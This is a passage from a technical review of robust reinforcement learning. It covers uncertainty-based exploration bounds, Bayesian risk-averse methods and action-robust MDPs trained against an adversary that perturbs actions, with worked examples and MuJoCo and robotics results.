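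This comparison is weaker evidence for the worst-case variance in particular. The paper lists a final random-action rate of 0.00001 for cart-pole. If the robust DQN used that rate, it had practically stopped exploring by the time the pole changed, taking about one random action in every 500 full episodes. Derman and colleagues did not test the original uncertainty equation in this comparison or try restarting the robust agent's random exploration. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) nevertheless repeats that DQN-URBE adapts much faster than robust methods with fixed uncertainty sets, although DQN-URBE's own set is fixed.

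### Tighter estimates of the variance

Later work showed that bounds of this type can be loose. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023), Luis, Bottero and colleagues report that Markou and Rasmussen found the original bound loose in 2019, and that this looseness harmed exploration in small problems. Zhou and co-authors tightened the bound in 2020. Luis and colleagues then derived a recursion that gives the exact posterior variance under similar assumptions. In their small example, the true variance is 15.7 and the 2020 bound is 21.3, about 36 percent too high.

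The excess comes from mixing two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reveal the probability that a push steadies the pole, but not how any single push will turn out. The 2020 bound ignores part of this second kind, which Luis and colleagues subtract. Without that correction, an agent may keep returning to states where outcomes are noisy but little is left to learn. On a grid that requires a long run of correct moves, their agent found the reward sooner than one that used the looser bound. The follow-up *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) applies the exact recursion to policies that account for risk. These results concern ordinary Q-values, so they do not correct URBE's bound for worst-case Q-values.

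According to *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), neural network estimates of value uncertainty are still brittle. The estimated uncertainty can collapse in regions without data, TD learning can destabilise it while propagating it backwards, and networks can lose the ability to adapt as their training targets keep changing. In a maze without rewards, a growing share of the network's neurons went dormant and the agent eventually stopped exploring. Regularly moving the exploration networks' weights part of the way towards new random values prevented this. These findings are relevant to DQN-URBE's second head, though Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied ordinary exploration.

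### Caution that fades as data arrive

Recent Bayesian methods let the agent become less cautious as it gathers data, which URBE's fixed ψ does not allow. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025), the agent scores an action by its average value over the worst share of the posterior. Wang and Zhou proved that the resulting underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) applies one risk measure to bad luck and another to errors in the model. Its algorithm alternates between updating the posterior and recomputing values, and Han, He and Liu proved that it converges to a near-optimal policy in the training environment.

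Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, object to adding bonuses based on visit counts to robust values. Such bonuses are largest when data are scarce, so exploration can then override the robust estimate. URBE's noise also shrinks with the visit count, though they do not single it out. Their agent starts with a low quantile of the posterior, which makes it cautious, and later raises the quantile, especially for actions it has rarely tried. They prove that its total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero.

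The proofs in all three papers are for finite states and actions, although Song and colleagues also tried a continuous-state version. The proofs also assume that the training environment stays the same. If the pole's length changed from 0.75 to 1.25, a posterior built from thousands of observations of the shorter pole would be concentrated on the wrong dynamics, and the agent would show little caution just when it needed it most.

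## Action robustness, which trains against an adversary that alters the agent's actions

The neural-network versions of the soft-robust and Bayesian methods both need a list of candidate transition models, which the designer has to guess. In their 2019 paper, Tessler and colleagues removed the need for this list by placing the uncertainty in the action. The agent chooses one action, but the environment may execute another. A single number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much control an adversary has over the executed action.

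Mannor and his coauthors defined two versions of action robustness. In the Probabilistic Action Robust MDP (PR-MDP), the environment executes the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's with probability α, which resembles an occasional sudden push. In the Noisy Action Robust MDP (NR-MDP), which requires continuous actions, the environment always executes a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b, (1 − α) · a + α · b. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight. For example, a frictionless block that is 25 percent heavier accelerates 20 percent less under the same push. An adversary with α = 0.1 has the same effect if it always pushes back as hard as the agent pushes, because 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a.

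In both versions the agent maximises its return against the worst possible adversary. Setting α to 0 gives an ordinary MDP.

### A cliff and a detour

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and reaching a goal is worth 10. The agent can take a three-step route beside a cliff or a safe six-step route. Without an adversary, the cliff route is worth 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57 and the safe route 10 × 0.95⁶ = 7.35, so an ordinary agent takes the cliff route.

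Now let α be 0.1 in a PR-MDP. On the cliff route, the adversary's worst action is a step over the edge, which ends the episode with no reward. The agent survives each step with probability 0.9, so the route is worth 10 × (0.9 × 0.95)³ = 6.25. On the safe route, the adversary can only waste a step. If the next position is worth v, the current one is worth x = 0.95 × (0.9v + 0.1x), which gives x ≈ 0.945v. Over six steps the route is worth 7.11, so the agent takes the detour. It prefers the detour once α exceeds about 0.056. If no disturbance ever comes, the detour is worth 1.22 less than the cliff route.

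### The uncertainty set behind α

A PR-MDP is a robust MDP in which α determines the uncertainty set. If the agent chooses a and the adversary b, the next-state probabilities are:

(1 − α) · P(s′ | s, a) + α · P(s′ | s, b)

Choosing b therefore amounts to choosing a transition model, and the reward mixes in the same way. The adversary can choose separately in each state, so the set is rectangular and the value of a state has a simple form:

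V(s) = (1 − α) · max Q(s, a) + α · min Q(s, b)

This brings back some of the conservatism of rectangular sets, but the adversary acts only with probability α and can take only actions that the agent could have taken.

The set also leaves out changes that a designer may care about. In every model in the set, the nominal outcome has a probability of at least 1 − α. In a simulator without randomness, lengthening the pole means that the same push always leads to a next state other than the nominal one, so no PR-MDP with α below 1 includes the longer pole. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can cope with a changed length or mass. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that action robustness can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance, and presented this as a trade-off for not having to specify an uncertainty set.

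### When the agent should randomise

In the PR-MDP, the agent never needs to act at random. The two terms in the value formula are separate, so the agent's best action doesn't depend on what the adversary would do in that step, and the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

In the NR-MDP, the adversary's best action depends on the agent's. Tessler and colleagues show this with a one-state problem in which both players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. When α is 0.1, the highest reward the agent can guarantee with a fixed action is 0.64. It can do this by always playing 1, to which the adversary responds with −1, making the executed action 0.8.

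If the agent instead flips a coin between −1 and 1, the average reward is 0.81 + 0.01b². The adversary knows the policy but not the result of the flip, so its best choice is b = 0, which guarantees the agent an average of 0.81. In a PR-MDP with the same reward, the agent would play 1 and the adversary would play 0, giving a value of 0.9 that the agent could not improve by flipping a coin.

### Soft policy iteration

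Tessler and colleagues solve the PR-MDP with soft policy iteration, in which "soft" means that the adversary's policy moves only part of the way in each round. A round has three steps:

1. With the adversary's policy held fixed, the algorithm finds the agent's best policy. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. In every state, it finds the adversary's most harmful action, which minimises the reward plus the discounted value of what follows.
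3. The new adversary plays this action with probability η and follows its old policy otherwise.

Tessler and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.95 and η = 1, this factor is 0.95 and the error halves within 14 rounds. With η = 0.1, it is 0.995 and halving may take 139 rounds. They expected smaller steps to be less sensitive to errors, but left that analysis for later. The values approach the solution from above, so stopping early leaves values that overstate what the agent can guarantee.

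The theorem allows continuous actions but assumes finitely many states and exact calculations. It doesn't cover the NR-MDP algorithm because of step 2. In the PR-MDP, the adversary only has to minimise, since the agent's action contributes separately. In the NR-MDP, this step would require solving a small game in every state, with random policies allowed. A similar convergence result holds if the algorithm solves these games exactly, but the neural-network version only follows gradients. Simple best responses can then cycle forever. In the squared-reward problem, the adversary answers the agent's 1 with −1, the agent moves to −1, the adversary moves to 1, and so on.

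Both versions have a further limitation when they use neural networks, because gradient training doesn't find the exact best policy that step 1 requires and the critic's values are only approximate. Tessler and colleagues therefore described their deep algorithm as a heuristic.

### Action-robust DDPG

The deep algorithm adds an adversary network to DDPG's actor and critic. It repeats the following steps:

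1. The actor and the adversary each propose an action. In the PR-MDP, the program picks one of them at random, choosing the adversary's with probability α. In the NR-MDP, it blends them. It then adds exploration noise, executes the result and stores the experience.
2. The actor shifts towards actions with higher Q-values, and the critic reduces its TD error. This step runs N times on batches of stored experience.
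3. The adversary makes one update towards actions with lower Q-values.

The critic estimates the value of the two players' joint behaviour. If a′ and b′ are their actions in the next state, the targets are:

- PR-MDP: r + γ · [(1 − α) · Q(s′, a′) + α · Q(s′, b′)]
- NR-MDP: r + γ · Q(s′, (1 − α) · a′ + α · b′)

Neither target includes a minimum over transition models, so the designer doesn't need the adjustable simulator that robust DQN requires. But the agent has to carry out the adversary's actions during training, which could damage a real robot.

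### Tests on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tested the algorithm in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of robot tasks. They tuned it on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using five values of α between 0.01 and 0.2, several update ratios and three exploration schemes. They trained each configuration with 5 random seeds and tested the final policy over 100 episodes, with body masses not used in training. They compared the algorithm with ordinary DDPG, using the exploration noise that worked best for DDPG.

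For the PR-MDP, α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best, and performance declined outside that range. These agents beat ordinary DDPG even when trained without exploration noise, apparently because the adversary's actions provided enough variety. NR-MDP agents were often competitive, but small changes to the settings could change their performance drastically, with no clear pattern. Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for both, with ten actor updates per adversary update in the PR-MDP and one in the NR-MDP.

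The researchers then used these settings on other tasks without further tuning. On most of them, both versions beat ordinary DDPG under disturbances and, to the researchers' surprise, without disturbances too. These results are better evidence than those on Hopper, where they had used the same kind of test to choose the settings.

Tessler and colleagues tested the policies by changing masses and sometimes replacing the agent's actions with random ones. They did not report a test against an adversary trained to defeat the finished policy, so the results show robustness to ordinary disturbances but don't measure the worst-case return that the method is meant to maximise.

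On InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, the PR-MDP agent did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggested that settings tuned on Hopper might not suit this task, or that an adversary with this much control might prevent the agent from learning to balance the pole.

Two further experiments compared the algorithm with its theory. In one, an off-policy test, the agent acted without interference from the adversary, which would be safer on a real machine, but still learned from the robust targets. The NR-MDP agent kept most of its advantage, but the PR-MDP agent did better than ordinary DDPG only when it trained with both the adversary's actions and the robust targets.

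The other experiment gave the adversary more updates than the actor. In theory this should make no difference in the PR-MDP, where the value is the same whichever player commits first, but it made the agents worse. The actor may have had too few updates, since total training time stayed the same, or the faster adversary may have driven training towards a poor solution.

### Noisy training for both players

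Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, blamed the gradient training. It looks for one fixed policy per player, although an NR-MDP may have no equilibrium of that kind. Even if one exists, training can stop somewhere else. They illustrate this with a simple function:

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

The agent chooses θ to raise f, and the adversary chooses ω to lower it. At θ = ω = 0, neither can gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium. But both gradients are also zero wherever θω = 0.5. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that idealised gradient training, with infinitely small steps, always ends on this curve if it starts with θω above 0.5. At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, for example, f is −0.25, the lowest payoff the agent can get against that adversary, but the agent stays there because its gradient is zero.

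Their remedy replaces each player's single policy with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over network weights. The algorithm samples from this distribution by adding random noise to each gradient step, a technique called Langevin dynamics. They proved that in the example, the noise on average moves the players off the curve and towards the equilibrium.

The algorithm averages the sampled weights and returns a single actor, so the finished agent doesn't randomise. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore claimed more stable training, not a better type of solution. Averaging could hurt in the squared-reward problem, where the two good actions are −1 and 1 and their mean, 0, guarantees no reward.

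Kamalaruban and colleagues tested NR-MDP agents with α = 0.1 on eight MuJoCo tasks, using five seeds and varying mass and friction after training. Noisy training gave more robust agents than the 2019 gradient method or a variant with a look-ahead optimiser. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because they searched 24 noise settings per task for their own method and 6 for each of the others. They also reported success on InvertedPendulum, which they described as a failure case of the earlier work. But Tessler and colleagues reported that failure for the PR-MDP, which Kamalaruban and colleagues did not test.

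They also trained agents with noisy updates and no adversary, and these did as well as or better than the gradient-trained agents that had faced one. So at least some of the robustness in such tests seems to come from noise during training rather than from preparing for the worst case.

### Robustness as regularisation

Tessler and colleagues suggested that their agents did better in undisturbed conditions because action robustness works as implicit regularisation. Regularisation usually means adding a penalty to the training objective, often to stop a model from fitting its training conditions too closely.

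Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved an exact link between the two ideas for problems with finitely many states and actions. If only the rewards are uncertain, planning for the worst case is the same as subtracting from the reward a penalty that depends on the policy. Suppose two actions have reward errors whose squares add up to at most 1. An agent that always takes the same action can lose up to 1, while an agent that picks either action with equal probability loses at most about 0.71 on average, so the penalty favours randomness.

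If the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty must also depend on the values of states. The agent can then subtract a known penalty instead of searching for the worst model at every update, which makes robust planning about as fast as ordinary planning. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates this equivalence and lists four other works that connect robustness with regularisation in reinforcement learning, but does not include the action-robustness paper among them.

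The PR-MDP fits this pattern. Rearranging its value formula gives the ordinary expected Q-value minus α times the gap between that value and the Q-value of the worst action. This penalty is large wherever a wrong action would greatly reduce the return, such as beside the cliff.

But such a penalty can't by itself explain better performance without disturbances. An ordinary agent that plans exactly already gets the highest undisturbed return, and the robust agent in the cliff example gets 1.22 less. The gains must therefore come from how the networks learn. The off-policy test suggests different causes for the two versions. Better exploration seems to partly explain the PR-MDP's gains, since its agents needed the adversary's actions during training. The NR-MDP agents kept most of their advantage without those actions, which fits the regularisation account better.

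### Sample efficiency, benchmarks and robots

Soft policy iteration assumes that the algorithm knows the rewards and transition probabilities. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to learn a PR-MDP policy from experience. The agent chooses actions using an optimistic estimate of the best robust value, while a simulated adversary uses a pessimistic estimate of the current policy's value. The difference between the estimates bounds how far the policy is from the best one.

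With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the algorithm needs on the order of S · A · H³ / ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within a small tolerance ε of the best robust value. No algorithm can improve on this rate even for ordinary MDPs, so guarding against the adversary requires little extra data. General algorithms for two-player games need A or H² times as many episodes. The result is for values stored in tables, so it does not apply to action-robust DDPG.

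Deep methods were hard to compare because researchers had no standard tests. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) assembled six MuJoCo tasks with common uncertainty sets that vary up to three physical parameters at once. One range varies a humanoid robot's torso mass from 0.1 to 16. Such ranges are hard for action-robust agents because, as Kamalaruban and colleagues pointed out, the NR-MDP covers only changes that a different action could imitate, and a robot's motors can't always reproduce the effect of a much heavier torso. Zouitine and colleagues also repeat the concern that gradient training of the NR-MDP may stop at points that aren't equilibria.

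Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained several action-robust DDPG policies for drones, each with a different α, to avoid relying on one fixed level of interference. A form of Thompson sampling that favours recent experience then switches between the policies. In simulated airspace with moving obstacles, the drones flew shorter paths and avoided conflicts more often than drones using robust methods that don't adapt. The attacks in these tests corrupted the drones' sensor data, although the policies had trained against altered actions.

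Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, used a related approach to prepare legged robots for faulty motors. They trained a policy on a fixed dataset, searched for the joint-torque disturbances that would harm it most, and fine-tuned it with those disturbances in some episodes. Computing the disturbances in advance avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but the disturbances may become less harmful as the policy changes.

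The fine-tuned robots were more robust than robots trained only on the dataset, especially when the test disturbances matched those in fine-tuning. Making the disturbances more frequent on a fixed schedule reduced performance under normal conditions. Ayabe and colleagues limited this loss by adjusting the frequency based on the robot's recent performance.
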